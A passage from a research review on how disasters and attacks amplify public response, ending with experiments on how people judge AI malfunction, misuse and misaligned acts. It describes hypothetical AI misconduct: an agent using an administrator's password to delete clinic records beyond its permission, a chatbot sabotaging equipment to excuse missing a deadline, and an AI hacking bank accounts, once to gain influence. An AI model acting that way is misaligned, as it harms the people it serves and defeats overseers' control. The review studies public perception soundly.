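- Larger events provoke more public response, which raises impact: .44 × .50 = .22.
- Larger events make people expect more harm in future, which adds to the public response and so to the impact: .66 × .24 × .50 = .08.

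The total effect is (.35)(.32) + (.44)(.50) + (.66)(.24)(.50) = .41.

Event scale, future risk and perceived incompetence together explained 71% of the differences in public response between events. Casualties had no detectable direct effect on public response, so the researchers removed that link from their model. Casualties still influenced societal impact slightly, partly by attracting coverage, with a total effect of .17, compared with .23 for perceived incompetence. The researchers concluded that people who judge an event by its casualties alone can badly underestimate its consequences.

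They repeated the study about seven months later with new students and twelve new experts, and report that their main conclusions held but many coefficients changed. The table below gives each factor's total effect on societal impact, calculated from the coefficients in the same way as the .41.

| Factor | First sample | Second sample | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public response | .50 | .43 | .48 |
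| Event scale | .41 | .26 | .32 |
| Media coverage | .32 | .39 | .39 |
| Property damage | .25 | .28 | .30 |
| Perceived incompetence | .23 | .30 | .29 |
| Casualties | .17 | .30 | .22 |
| Future risk | .12 | .17 | .16 |

In the second sample, casualties predicted the wider consequences exactly as well as perceived incompetence did. The claim that incompetence is a better predictor than the number of victims therefore depends heavily on the first sample, though the combined figures still somewhat support it. The link between signal and public response was stronger in the second sample than in the first. The coefficient from perceived incompetence to public response rose from .42 to .60 and the one from future risk from .24 to .40, while the direct effect of event scale fell from .44 to .13.

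### Students' intentions and experts' guesses

The 71% is weaker support for signal value than it sounds, because the same students rated both the signal and the response. A general sense of alarm may have raised both, as in the 1984 ratings. The figure also describes averages, not individuals. Finally, the response consists of intentions, and students who say they would join a pressure group over pesticide in pancake mix may never do so.

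The wording of the question about future risk is a less obvious problem. Signal value is about how much an event changes people's minds, but the question asked how far other people are at risk from future events of this kind, which measures how high people think the risk is. Someone who has always thought toxic dumps dangerous would give a new dump a high score without having learned anything. The question about incompetence is closer to the definition, since it asks what the event implies about how well people are managing such risks.

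The study also lacks a measure of the events' actual impact. The twelve experts estimated political and economic impact after discussion, and the two ratings had a correlation of .95, so the experts were probably giving one general impression of how big each event had been. They may have formed that impression partly from the amount of news they remembered. Impact can also increase coverage, because a congressional hearing or a lawsuit produces more stories. Burns and colleagues think they probably overestimated the direct effect of coverage on impact.

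Finally, the study could not test a central idea in the theory of social amplification, that news changes what people think of a risk. Many of the students may have read nothing about an event except the one-line summary, even if newspapers had run many stories about it.

### What gets into the news

According to Slovic's lecture slides, the signal value of a mishap determines how much coverage it gets. Data from Burns and colleagues only partly support this. The number of follow-up stories correlated at .47 with property damage, .36 with casualties, .35 with future risk and only .17 with perceived incompetence.

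Freudenburg, Coleman and colleagues (1996), in *Media Coverage of Hazard Events*, tested whether emotional content increased coverage in the larger set of 128 events and found that it did not. Only objective factors, such as the number of casualties and the amount of damage, had a significant effect. The lead author told the press that this was "contrary to our expectations", according to *Media underplay technology hazards*.

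The researchers then checked whether emotion entered through headlines and loaded words instead. They compared the original stories with factual summaries of the same events and found that the stories were generally less emotional, even when the event involved nuclear or toxic hazards. They favour the explanation that reporters let officials set the tone, which makes the authorities look more responsible than the bare facts would suggest.

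The Oregon students read bare summaries, so they may have judged the managers more harshly than newspaper readers did. If so, the structural model describes how people respond to the facts of an event before they hear from officials, and it may overstate how suspicious people are of the managers after reading real news coverage.

In *Reporting on Risk*, Singer and Endreny found essentially no relation between how many news stories a hazard got and how many deaths it caused. This is compatible with Freudenburg and colleagues' finding that events with more victims got more stories, because all 128 of their events had already reached a newspaper. Many common causes of death kill people one at a time and seldom amount to an event. Singer and Endreny also found that the hazards with the most stories in 1960 tended to be those with the most in 1984, so editors' sense of what is newsworthy changes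 slowly, though a disaster can still change it. In the period they monitored, many stories covered the space shuttle, but none mentioned its risks until Challenger exploded.

### Twenty years of risk news

Studies of single events cannot show how much attention a disaster gets compared with everything else in the news. For *Media amplification under the floodlight*, Bryce, Dowling and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 271,854 articles published by 17 American news outlets between January 2000 and July 2021. Each article contained the word "risk" and at least one related word, such as "threat" or "safety". A computer program sorted the articles by the words that tend to occur together, and the researchers grouped the results into seven categories, including health, technology and geopolitics.

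They then looked for sudden bursts of news and found 237 days on which a category had unusually heavy coverage, after allowing for seasons and long-term trends. They counted a story as a "signal event" if it dominated at least two such days within a month, with 15 or more articles on each. Fourteen events qualified, including the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, the withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, Hurricane Katrina, the financial crisis, the Fukushima meltdowns and five stages of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each received about 40 days of coverage on average, and together they account for only about 3% of the articles.

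The name "signal event" is slightly misleading, because a burst of news is not the same as signal value. The study did not measure what readers came to expect, and newspapers can cover a hurricane heavily without readers concluding that hurricanes are more dangerous than they had thought.

Although no terrorist attack is among the fourteen, the attacks of September 2001 had a large effect on the figures. Articles on air safety increased by 290% afterwards, and coverage of geopolitical risk grew by 126% from 2000 to 2003, as reporters moved on to the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Bryce and colleagues describe this as a cascade, in which one event leads to others and the coverage spreads from subject to subject. They found only one other, the pandemic. Coverage of the remaining events, including the two big technological accidents, stayed mostly within each event's own category.

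The attacks of 2001 are weak evidence that attacks in general have wider consequences than accidents, because they killed nearly 3,000 people and led to two wars, and no technological accident in the data had comparable effects. Smaller attacks did not set off wider consequences. The data breaches at Target, Yahoo, Equifax and Sony received only moderate coverage, and none became a signal event.

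The pandemic also pushed other dangers out of the news, such as the opioid crisis and risks to women's health. An accident may therefore seem to have had a weak signal only because it happened in a month with a lot of other news. Anyone who compares two real events has to consider this.

### Ginna

The January 1982 accident at the Ginna nuclear plant in New York State is a useful test because it resembled the one at Three Mile Island. According to *Stacking the Deck for Disaster*, published the next month in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson, radioactive water leaked into the cooling system and escaped into the air as steam. As technicians tried to lower the pressure, a valve stuck, the pressure dropped too fast, and water in the reactor began to boil. A backup valve prevented the core from being exposed. The federal regulator classed the accident as a serious failure, and the owner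 expected the cleanup to take six months.

No licensing freeze like the earlier one followed. One possible reason is that people had already raised their estimate of the risk. In the earlier example of a new technology, the first accident tripled the estimated risk, but a second one three years later would raise it by only about two-thirds because the estimate would already reflect the first.

Two-thirds is still a large increase, so repetition cannot be the whole explanation. People may also have drawn a different lesson from Ginna than from Three Mile Island. At Three Mile Island the operators misread their instruments and half the core boiled dry, while at Ginna the equipment meant to contain a leak eventually did, which is some evidence in favour of the safeguards. Even if people were equally alarmed, the consequences of Ginna may have been smaller because utilities had stopped ordering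 reactors in 1978 and had fewer plans left to cancel by 1982.

These explanations all fit a single case, so we cannot use it to choose between them. But Ginna and Three Mile Island involved the same technology, only three years apart, so a technology's place on the scales of dread and unknown risk is not enough to predict the consequences of an accident.

### Opinion after nuclear accidents

Researchers measured people's expectations more directly by surveying residents within 50 miles of the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, 1980 and 1982. *Risk cognition and the public* reports that most residents thought a similar accident would happen once or twice more in their lifetimes, and that they believed the public was continuing to lose trust in the government and the utilities. Yet most also wanted nuclear plants to keep operating, with better safeguards. People can evidently take an accident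 as a warning of more accidents without wanting to give up the technology.

*Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, by the American polling firm Bisconti Research, reports that national support for building more nuclear plants took three years to drop after the Three Mile Island accident. It attributes the delay to the energy crisis and the revolution in Iran, which made new power stations seem necessary in 1979. By 1982, energy was no longer a public concern. On this account, support fell more because of a declining need for electricity than because of fear. But the Ginna accident also happened in 1982, and the timing alone doesn't rule out that it contributed.

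Bisconti Research thinks that observers have also misunderstood how Chernobyl and Fukushima affected American opinion. After Fukushima, Germany shut eight reactors within months and set a date for closing the rest, whereas the United States, Britain and France kept most of theirs running.

All these countries saw the same accident, so their different responses must come from differences between the countries. Fukushima was relevant to Germany if it showed that a rich, technically advanced country could fail to supervise its nuclear industry. Germans had little to learn from it if it showed only that some sea walls are too low, because tsunamis are not a serious danger to German reactors. Germany also had a strong anti-nuclear movement before 2011, which had long argued for the first interpretation. The German decision is poor evidence of how strong the signal was, because the accident may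 mainly have helped one side win an old dispute.

### The Tylenol poisonings

The best-documented attack with large indirect effects is the poisoning of Tylenol, then the leading American painkiller. In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking capsules that someone had filled with cyanide, and the police never found the killer.

At first nobody knew whether this was an attack. *The fight to save Tylenol* (Moore, 1982) describes how the manufacturer, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, spent the first day trying to find out whether the poison had come from its own factory. The company told reporters that it kept no cyanide there, then had to admit it used some for testing. Early the next morning it learned that the sixth victim's capsules came from a different factory, in Texas. Poisoning at both factories would have been almost impossible, so someone must have tampered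 with the bottles in Chicago.

The company's surveys soon found that 87% of Tylenol users said they realized the maker was not responsible, but 61% still said they were unlikely to buy the capsules in future. Blame therefore cannot explain most of the reaction.

The expectation of further poisonings explains more of it. The killer was at large, anyone could open a bottle on a shop shelf, and within a week an apparent copycat used strychnine in California. But half of the users also said they were unlikely to buy Tylenol tablets, which are much harder to poison than capsules, so expectation does not explain everything. The name itself had become frightening, which is closer to stigma than to signal value.

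The authorities worried about the attacker's reaction as well as the public's. When the chairman of Johnson & Johnson wanted to recall the capsules, the FBI advised against it because it would show the killer he was winning. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) feared that a recall would cause more anxiety than it relieved. After the strychnine case the FDA changed its mind, and the company recalled 31 million bottles at a cost of about $100 million.

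### Who paid for the poisonings

Tylenol's market share fell from 37% to 7% but was back at 30% a year later, according to Retail Brew's *Total recall* (2022). Customers had mostly switched to other brands. Moore reports that the maker of a rival painkiller with the same active ingredient was running its factories around the clock. Buyers seem to have connected the danger with the brand rather than with open shelves, since most of the rival bottles stood on open shelves too.

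Burns and colleagues quote an estimate that the poisonings cost Johnson & Johnson's shareholders $2.11 billion, some twenty times the cost of the recall, and cost shareholders of other companies that sold over-the-counter medicines about $4.06 billion. The estimate comes from Mitchell (1989), *The Impact of External Parties on Brand-Name Capital*, which argues that most of the loss was damage to a valuable brand name.

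*The Tylenol Incident, Ensuing Regulation, and Stock Prices* (1992) gives higher figures for the losses, $2.31 billion for Johnson & Johnson and $8.68 billion for 28 other drug companies. More importantly, it reports that shares in the other companies fell while the government was drawing up packaging rules, not around the time of the poisonings. On this evidence, the damage spread to the rest of the industry through regulation, as much of the cost of Three Mile Island had, rather than through a loss of trust in painkillers generally.

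These totals are less exact than they look. The 1992 study estimates Johnson & Johnson's loss at about 29% of its market value, while Moore, writing at the time, reports that the shares fell seven points from just over 46, or about 15%, and then recovered a little. Studies of this kind usually compare a share's price with where it would have been had it moved with the market as expected, so part of the difference may be a gain that Johnson & Johnson's shares missed as the market rose.

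The House of Representatives held a hearing two weeks after the first Tylenol deaths, and members of Congress criticized the FDA over packaging, according to HeinOnline's *Poison on the Shelves* (2020). An attack by an unknown criminal thus raised a question about a regulator's competence, which is the kind of message the theory associates with accidents. In November 1982 the FDA required tamper-resistant packaging for all medicines sold without prescription, according to Hamm's *An Economic Study of the New Tamper-Resistant Packaging Regulation* (1983). Congress took another year to make tampering a federal crime, in a law that the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tampering With Consumer Products* describes as a response to the deaths.

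Sealed packaging lowers the chance that any poisoner will succeed, and buyers can see for themselves whether someone has opened the bottle. This may be why customers came back although the killer was still free. Their return is evidence that fear can fade before the police solve the case, although the anthrax letters of 2001 seemed to suggest otherwise. Advertising and the passage of time may also have helped, and we cannot tell from the record how much of the recovery was due to the seals.

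In 1986 somebody poisoned Tylenol capsules again, despite the new packaging. Johnson & Johnson's shares fell $5.50 in a week, or about 10%, to close at $48, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tylenol Maker Faces Difficult Task to Rescue Product*. Mitchell found that no other poisoning after 1982 caused a significant loss in the stock market, which he attributes to the other painkillers having less valuable brand names. Signal value may also explain the difference. People learned little from the poisoning of another painkiller after 1982, but the second attack on Tylenol showed them that the new packaging could fail.

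### Comparing accidents with attacks

The closest accidental counterpart to the Tylenol case is a medicine that is itself found to be dangerous. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, studied a series of such discoveries made shortly before Congress tightened American drug law in 1962. Share prices fell for the drugs' manufacturers and for the industry as a whole. But sales of other drugs did not fall, nor did the shares of European companies that did little business in the United States. In the 1970s and 1980s, when no comparable law was coming, recalls hurt only the company that had made the drug.

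This closely matches what happened in 1982. Whether the harm was accidental or deliberate, losses spread to other companies when investors expected new rules, and were otherwise limited to the product. Whether an event affects a whole industry may depend mainly on whether it exposes a weakness that a regulator can order every company to fix. Intent would then matter less than the theme park experiment suggests. But these studies measure what shareholders expected, and shareholders can expect expensive regulation without being afraid.

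The larger databases are not much help in comparing accidents with attacks. Burns and colleagues chose their events from a classification of technological hazards that has no category for deliberate harm. Their model includes future risk and managers' competence, but not the possibility that an attacker might try again. Bryce and colleagues sorted news by subject, not by cause.

Good pairs of accidents and attacks are rare, and more data would not solve the problem. Accidents tend to happen where equipment or supervision is weak, whereas attackers choose their targets, often for the attention they will attract. An attack is therefore likely to get more coverage than an accident that does the same damage, even if readers don't care about intent. Official responses also differ, with engineers leading after an accident and police after an attack, and this affects how long the story lasts and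 how it ends. Finally, people see the second event in any pair in light of what they learned from the first.

A better comparison might come from single events whose cause is unclear at first. For about a day in 1982, factory contamination could have explained the Tylenol deaths, until news from Texas ruled it out. The physical harm was the same before and after that news. If researchers had asked people what they expected on both days, the difference would have shown how much discovering an attacker strengthens or weakens a signal. Johnson & Johnson's surveys began too late to measure this.

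## Experiments on AI: how people read malfunction, misuse and misaligned acts

Experimenters can invent matched events, which the record of real incidents lacks. For AI, they need three versions of each event instead of two: a malfunction, misuse and a misaligned act. Most experiments on AI harm measure blame, and only a few measure what people expect to happen next.

### What each kind of incident would signal

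*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), identifies six ways AI leads to harm. It draws on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. Three of the six ways are intentional: people design a system to do harm, misuse a system meant for something else, or attack the system itself. The other three are unintentional: the system fails, the people supervising it fail, or a working system does damage because somebody put it in the wrong setting.

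A malfunction is a failure of the system, such as an error, a breakdown or a biased result. It gives people reason to suspect the system's design and testing, and often its supervision. In one of Hoffmann's cases, a testing organization used voice recognition software to catch people who sat English exams in place of would-be immigrants to Britain. The software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Reviewers should have concluded that it was broken, but they declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid, and the government cancelled visas and began deportations.

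Misuse is evidence of a hostile user, and perhaps also of weak safeguards. How much it reveals about the developer depends on whether a careful company could have prevented it. Hoffmann thinks prevention is often very hard, because a filter that stops a model from writing fraudulent emails will probably stop it from writing some honest ones. Many cases of misuse are therefore weak evidence of bad management, though a case is stronger evidence if the user got past the safeguards with a trick the developer had known about for months.

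Misaligned acts have no category of their own. Hoffmann's scheme would probably count them as system failures, since no person intended the harm. But it sorts incidents by what people intended, which leaves out the feature that makes a misaligned act unusual. The public may find such acts just as hard to place, and could read one in at least three ways:

- As a technology out of control, in which case it is evidence about every system that developers build in a similar way.
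- As the work of a hostile actor, which may try again and find a way around new defences, as human attackers do.
- As the product of a careless firm, in which case it is mostly evidence about that firm.

### One incident in three versions

Suppose an AI agent deletes 10,000 appointment records at a clinic. The staff need a week to restore them, and 500 patients wait longer for treatment. In the malfunction version, the clinic asked the agent to remove duplicate records, and a software fault made it treat the originals as duplicates. In the misuse version, a man with a grudge against the clinic told the agent to break in and delete everything. In the misaligned version, the clinic asked the agent to free storage space by morning. The agent had no permission to delete the records, so it found an administrator's password and used it to delete them.

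The predictions in the table are inferences from the earlier arguments about Bayes' rule, not experimental results.

| Version | What it is evidence of | Where to expect more harm | News that should calm people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | A software fault, perhaps poor testing | Other clinics that use the same agent | The developer has found and repaired the fault |
| Misuse | A hostile user, perhaps weak safeguards | Wherever this man or an imitator might strike | The man had no allies and is in prison, and the safeguards were sound |
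| Misaligned act | An agent that breaks rules to finish a task, perhaps a flawed training method | Wherever this agent, or one with similar training, has access to anything valuable | Retraining has removed the behaviour |

On this reasoning, the misaligned act should usually have the highest signal value. Few people have much experience of such acts, so one case can greatly change their estimate of the risk, and the behaviour could appear in many tasks unrelated to clinics. It is also the hardest kind of incident to reassure people about, because a developer can show customers a repaired line of code more easily than it can show that an agent will not break some other rule next month.

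The malfunction should usually have the lowest signal value, because people are used to software that loses data. Its signal value could be higher if the mistake looked absurd. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), a post on an economics blog, quotes research in which people inferred too much from AI failures on tasks that humans find easy. An agent that cannot tell a duplicate from an original may seem incompetent at everything, although AI systems that fail at easy tasks can still do well at hard ones.

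How people read misuse will probably depend more on the details than how they read malfunction or misaligned acts. If an agent obeyed a man's plain request to destroy a clinic's records, the story would be as much about the developer as about the man.

Malfunction, misuse and misaligned acts could easily rank in a different order in a particular case. A fault in an agent that 5,000 clinics use is worse news than a misaligned act by an agent that only one clinic uses.

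### Errors that count against other systems

People seem to generalise from one algorithm's mistake to other algorithms more than they generalise from one person's mistake to other people. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, tested this in 13 studies with 3,724 participants. In most of the studies, participants read about a government programme that had gone wrong, sometimes in a lightly edited version of a real news story. Half read that an algorithm had made the mistake, and half read that a person had. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make the same kind of mistake, usually in a different state. This rating is close to signal value because it concerns future failures rather than blame.

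| Failure in the story | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disability care in Arkansas | 205 | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Social security payments in Britain | 300 | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Fraud checks in Michigan (technology workers) | 202 | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
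| Family benefits in Michigan (parents) | 201 | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
| Complaints to a consumer agency | 200 | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |

These gaps are moderate. A randomly chosen reader of the algorithm story would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen reader of the other story 60% to 68% of the time. The effect appeared even among the technology workers, and in the study of 502 people it was about as large for those who scored well on a test about AI as for those who scored badly. It was larger among people who felt uncomfortable with new technology.

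Longoni and colleagues attribute the effect to people's belief that algorithms are more alike than humans are. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that do this kind of work at 5.60 and that of people who do it at 4.46. This difference could account for about 70% of the gap in expected failures. That figure is only suggestive, because participants rated similarity after making their predictions and may have been justifying them.

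A further study with 403 people is better evidence because the researchers varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that the states' algorithms had little in common because different contractors had trained them. Participants who did not read this rated failure at 5.28 for another algorithm and 4.39 for another person. Those who did gave ratings of 4.64 and 4.45, and the difference was no longer significant. The effect also disappeared in another study when the second algorithm assisted a human official who made the final decision.

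An important weakness of these studies as evidence about signal value is that every participant read about a failure before giving an estimate. Part of the gap may therefore reflect an existing belief that algorithms are bad at calculating benefits, not something participants learned from the story. The study on similarity is partial evidence against this explanation, because a general dislike of algorithms should have persisted when participants learned that different contractors had trained them. But some participants may have taken that information as a hint not to generalize.

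Generalizing from one system to another is not obviously a mistake. Suppose people think there is a 10% chance that a developer's training method is flawed. In any year, agents trained with a flawed method have a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, and other agents have a 3% chance. Before any incident, each developer has a 5.7% chance of one in a given year. One incident raises the probability that the method behind it is flawed from 10% to about 53%, and the chance of another incident the following year to about 17%.

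What people should then expect from a second developer depends on whether they think it trains its agents in the same way:

- If it certainly does, they should expect 17% there too.
- If the two methods are unrelated, they should still expect 5.7%.
- If they think both are equally likely, they should expect about 11%.

Longoni and colleagues consider the similarity between government algorithms mostly imaginary, because agencies buy or build them separately. The similarity is more real when companies build their products on the same language model. As Hoffmann notes, an insurance company's chatbot may run on a model from OpenAI, and a fault in that model could affect many other firms' chatbots. People who know only that two products use AI cannot tell whether they share a model.

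The failures also affected people's stated willingness to apply for benefits. Some parents read about the algorithm's mistakes and then considered applying for family benefits that an algorithm would calculate. They were less inclined to apply, by 0.55 standard deviations, than parents who read about a person's mistakes and considered benefits that a person would calculate. For disability benefits, the difference was 0.27 standard deviations.

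### One AI's wrongdoing and the reputation of the rest

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied a deliberate act instead of a mistake. Participants read about an assistant, either a chatbot or a human, in an office facing a deadline. In one version, the assistant knowingly installed malicious software on the company's equipment to use the damage as an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it installed ordinary software and the day passed normally. The chatbot's sabotage is a misaligned act because no user had asked for it, though the motive is more typical of a human.

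Participants then rated how likely the assistant was to behave badly in various ways, such as doing something illegal after an authority had told it not to. They also rated the group it belonged to. The experiment included an uneventful day for comparison, so it measured how much the event itself changed opinion, which the studies of government algorithms did not.

| Group that participants rated (1 to 7) | After an ordinary day | After the sabotage | Rise |
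|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| First experiment: human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Second experiment: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Second experiment: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first experiment, with 720 people, the sabotage damaged the reputation of both kinds of assistant. The rise was larger for chatbots, but the difference was just short of statistical significance. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that spillover is equal for chatbots and people. (The paper also states that the chatbot's own rating rose more than the human's, but its averages show rises of 1.90 and 2.63, the other way round.)

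The second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about all AIs and all humans instead of assistants. The spillover to AIs in general was about 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a one-page story about a single imaginary system. The spillover to humans in general was close to zero, a difference that Manoli and colleagues call a double standard.

Yet even after the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general less likely to behave badly than humans in general (3.61 versus 4.15). The double standard was that they changed their minds more about AIs than about humans. Bayes' rule may explain why. People know of many humans who have behaved badly but few AI systems that have, so one bad act changes their view of AI more, just as an accident changes their view of a new technology more than their view of the railway. If so, spillover should shrink as people gain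 experience of AI.

The rival explanation, from the benefit studies, is that AI systems all seem alike. If that is right, spillover should continue until people learn to tell systems apart, however many incidents they hear about. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because AI was both less familiar than humanity and seemingly more uniform.

Some participants may also have found the story hard to accept. About 18% of the people recruited did not finish or failed the checks, and more participants than the researchers expected could not say afterwards whether the assistant was an AI or a human. The experiment also had no version in which the chatbot installed the malicious software by mistake, so it does not show that a misaligned act damages other systems more than a malfunction does.

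### Identical crashes

Most experiments that hold the harm constant are about self-driving cars. They involve malfunctions or poor driving, not deliberate acts, but they show when people treat a machine's accident as worse than a person's.

In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in Britain six traffic emergencies, such as a child running out between parked cars. Each ended in a near miss, a minor accident or an injury. Half the participants read that the driver was an experienced human and half that it was a computer, both with impeccable safety records. In five of the six emergencies, participants blamed the computer more, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In the sixth, where bus passengers had got off and stepped into the road, participants blamed the human more by a similar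 amount.

The researchers suspected that this depended on what people think each driver is good at. People might expect a human to guess that passengers will cross in front of a bus, and a computer to react faster to something nobody could foresee. The researchers tested this with another 200 people by varying how clear the warning signs were. In one pair of stories, a pedestrian either faced the road and looked both ways before stepping out, or faced away and stepped backwards. As predicted, participants tended to blame the human more when the signs were clear and the computer more when they were weak, but the effect was small and only just significant.

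If they are right, people judge a machine by what they think it should be able to do, rather than holding all machines to one harsher standard. An accident would then have high signal value when it shows that a machine is bad at something people had assumed it was good at. For example, people may doubt everything else an agent does if it gets a sum wrong, but few will be surprised if it misses sarcasm.

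Participants also rated how much they trusted the driver to operate safely in future, which bears more directly on signal value. For the computer, these ratings correlated strongly with how much participants had trusted self-driving cars before the experiment, at about .6. For the human, the corresponding correlations were between .12 and .29. People apparently judged the human driver as an individual and the computer as an example of a technology, which fits the spillover studies.

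The outcome also mattered when it should not have. Participants blamed the computer more only if something or somebody got hit, and the gap in trust was smaller after near misses. In the story of the child, for example, the car swerved the same way whether it missed everything or hit a parked car, so the near miss was just as informative about how well the car drives. Yet people took less notice of it, as the nuclear industry did when relief valves stuck open before Three Mile Island.

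Experience judging real cases does not seem to stop people from treating machines more harshly than humans. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. An older experiment found a similar result with ordinary participants, but it is less convincing. As Zhang and colleagues point out, it described the machine's error as a malfunction and the human's as inattentiveness, so participants may have been reacting to the wording.

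### When a person shares control

The pattern changes when a human could have prevented the crash. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues described cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. Participants rated blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

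If only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, and whether the driver was a human or a machine hardly mattered. In the first study, with 786 people, making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's blame rating, while being human added two.

When both made a mistake, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. Having a human present seems to have lowered the machine's rating. In a second study, of 382 people, a fully automated car scored 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. When a human shared control, the machine scored 60 as the main driver and 49 as the second driver. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the gap between human and machine was only 11 points in a later study of 375 people and fewer than three in the largest study, of 2,000.

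People may even blame humans who have no control. *Who's to blame when partially automated vehicles crash?* (Young, 2022) describes a study in which drivers of partly automated cars got most of the blame for crashes they could not reasonably have avoided. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments with 2,668 people. When a car injured a pedestrian, participants held the occupants of driverless cars more responsible than passengers in ordinary taxis, although neither group was driving.

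Awad and colleagues worry that the public will react too little to faulty machines in cars with shared control. If people blame a crash on an inattentive driver, it seems to reveal something about that driver but little about the thousands of other cars with the same software, so it has little signal value. This attenuation could also happen with AI agents. Many of them work for a user who could in principle have checked their work, so people might mistake a serious fault for repeated carelessness by users.

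### Who chose the harmful act

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) comes closest to comparing misuse with misaligned acts. About 160 British and American participants each read one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts and people lose money. In the first, the user orders the system to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user only asks for money, and the system decides to hack. In the third, the system comes to want more influence over society, concludes that it needs money for this, and hacks the accounts.

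Participants rated the system and the user separately, from 0 to 100, on how much each had caused the outcome, could have foreseen it and deserved blame.

| Version | Cause: AI / user | Blame: AI / user | Foresight: AI / user |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking (misuse) | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 52 / 81 |
| AI chooses the method (misaligned act) | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 69 / 42 |
| AI chooses goal and method (misaligned act) | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 69 / 41 |

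Participants put most of the blame on whoever chose the crime. They blamed the user more than the system for misuse, by about one standard deviation, and the system more than the user for the two misaligned acts, by about half of one. (These are standard deviations of the difference between each person's two ratings, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier effect sizes.) But participants clearly did not treat the misaligned acts as misuse with the roles reversed, since they gave an innocent user 50 points of blame merely for asking a system to make money, perhaps because they thought somebody should have been watching it.

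The third version, in which the system sought power, drew almost exactly as much blame as the second, in which it broke the law to carry out an instruction. This is surprising because a machine that seeks power is the standard villain of science fiction. If the same is true outside the laboratory, people will hold a system responsible for a misaligned act even without a sinister motive. The two acts could still differ in signal value. A system that hacks banks because someone asked for money may stop when it has the money, whereas one that seeks influence has a reason to continue. Participants did not say what they expected either system to do next.

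A follow-up experiment reversed the roles, with the AI asking for money and a human deciding to hack the accounts. Participants gave the human about 94 points of blame, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same decision. People evidently treat an AI system as something between a tool and a criminal. This is some evidence against the idea that they see a misaligned act as the work of a hostile actor, at least when the story does not describe the system as hostile.

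### The developer's share

Another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, again with about 160 people, added the developer to the story. In the misuse version, the developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the misaligned version, the developer had never run the tests. Participants considered the developer a major cause in both. In the misuse version, they thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm than the user who ordered it, but they blamed the user more.

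Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, especially in the misaligned version, but barely changed those of the AI. This supports the careless-firm reading, though people held both the firm and the AI responsible.

The experiment cannot show whether misuse or a misaligned act reflects worse on a developer, because the developer behaved differently in the two stories. The developer was also careless in both, and the result might have been very different if it had tested its system thoroughly. If people treat an incident as evidence about management, such testing should change how they judge the developer.

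How researchers ask about blame also changes the answer. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases of unintended harm from generative AI, including a weight-loss plan and a loss of data. Each participant considered two cases and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. Only 36% assigned any fault to the AI, but in the bank stories the AI averaged 74 points for blame when it chose to hack.

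The results probably differ partly because the jurors' percentages had to add up to 100, so blaming the machine more meant blaming someone else less. The jurors had also learned a legal test of fault, and none of their cases involved a system that deliberately broke the law. Both results are consistent with people blaming AI more for misaligned acts than for malfunctions, but the comparison is too loose to show that they do.

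Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Jurors who had blamed the AI moved some of its share to the victim or the user, rather than all of it to the company, in 27% to 73% of cases, depending on the method of calculation. A court case may therefore put the blame on a careless customer rather than an unreliable machine, and other customers would then learn less about the machine from it.

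### Blame and expectation

Blame is an imperfect guide to signal value. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which customers forgave a brand more readily when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. Their own studies found that people expect an algorithm's failure to recur elsewhere more than a person's. People may excuse a machine that could not have known better and still expect the next one to fail in the same way. An attacker, by contrast, can be fully to blame but no longer dangerous once in prison.

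Some evidence suggests that misaligned acts change expectations as well as blame. One source is the experiment with the office saboteur. The other is a set of focus groups described in Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), in which the story of a real misaligned act made catastrophic risk seem plausible to conservatives whom company leaders' warnings had not persuaded. Engagious gives no figures, had no control group, and changed other parts of its script at the same time.

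No experiment seems to have compared a malfunction, misuse and a misaligned act that cause the same harm, and none of the studies described here measures how each affects support for regulation. The three predictions for the clinic therefore remain untested, including that the misaligned act will have the highest signal value.

### An experiment that would compare all three

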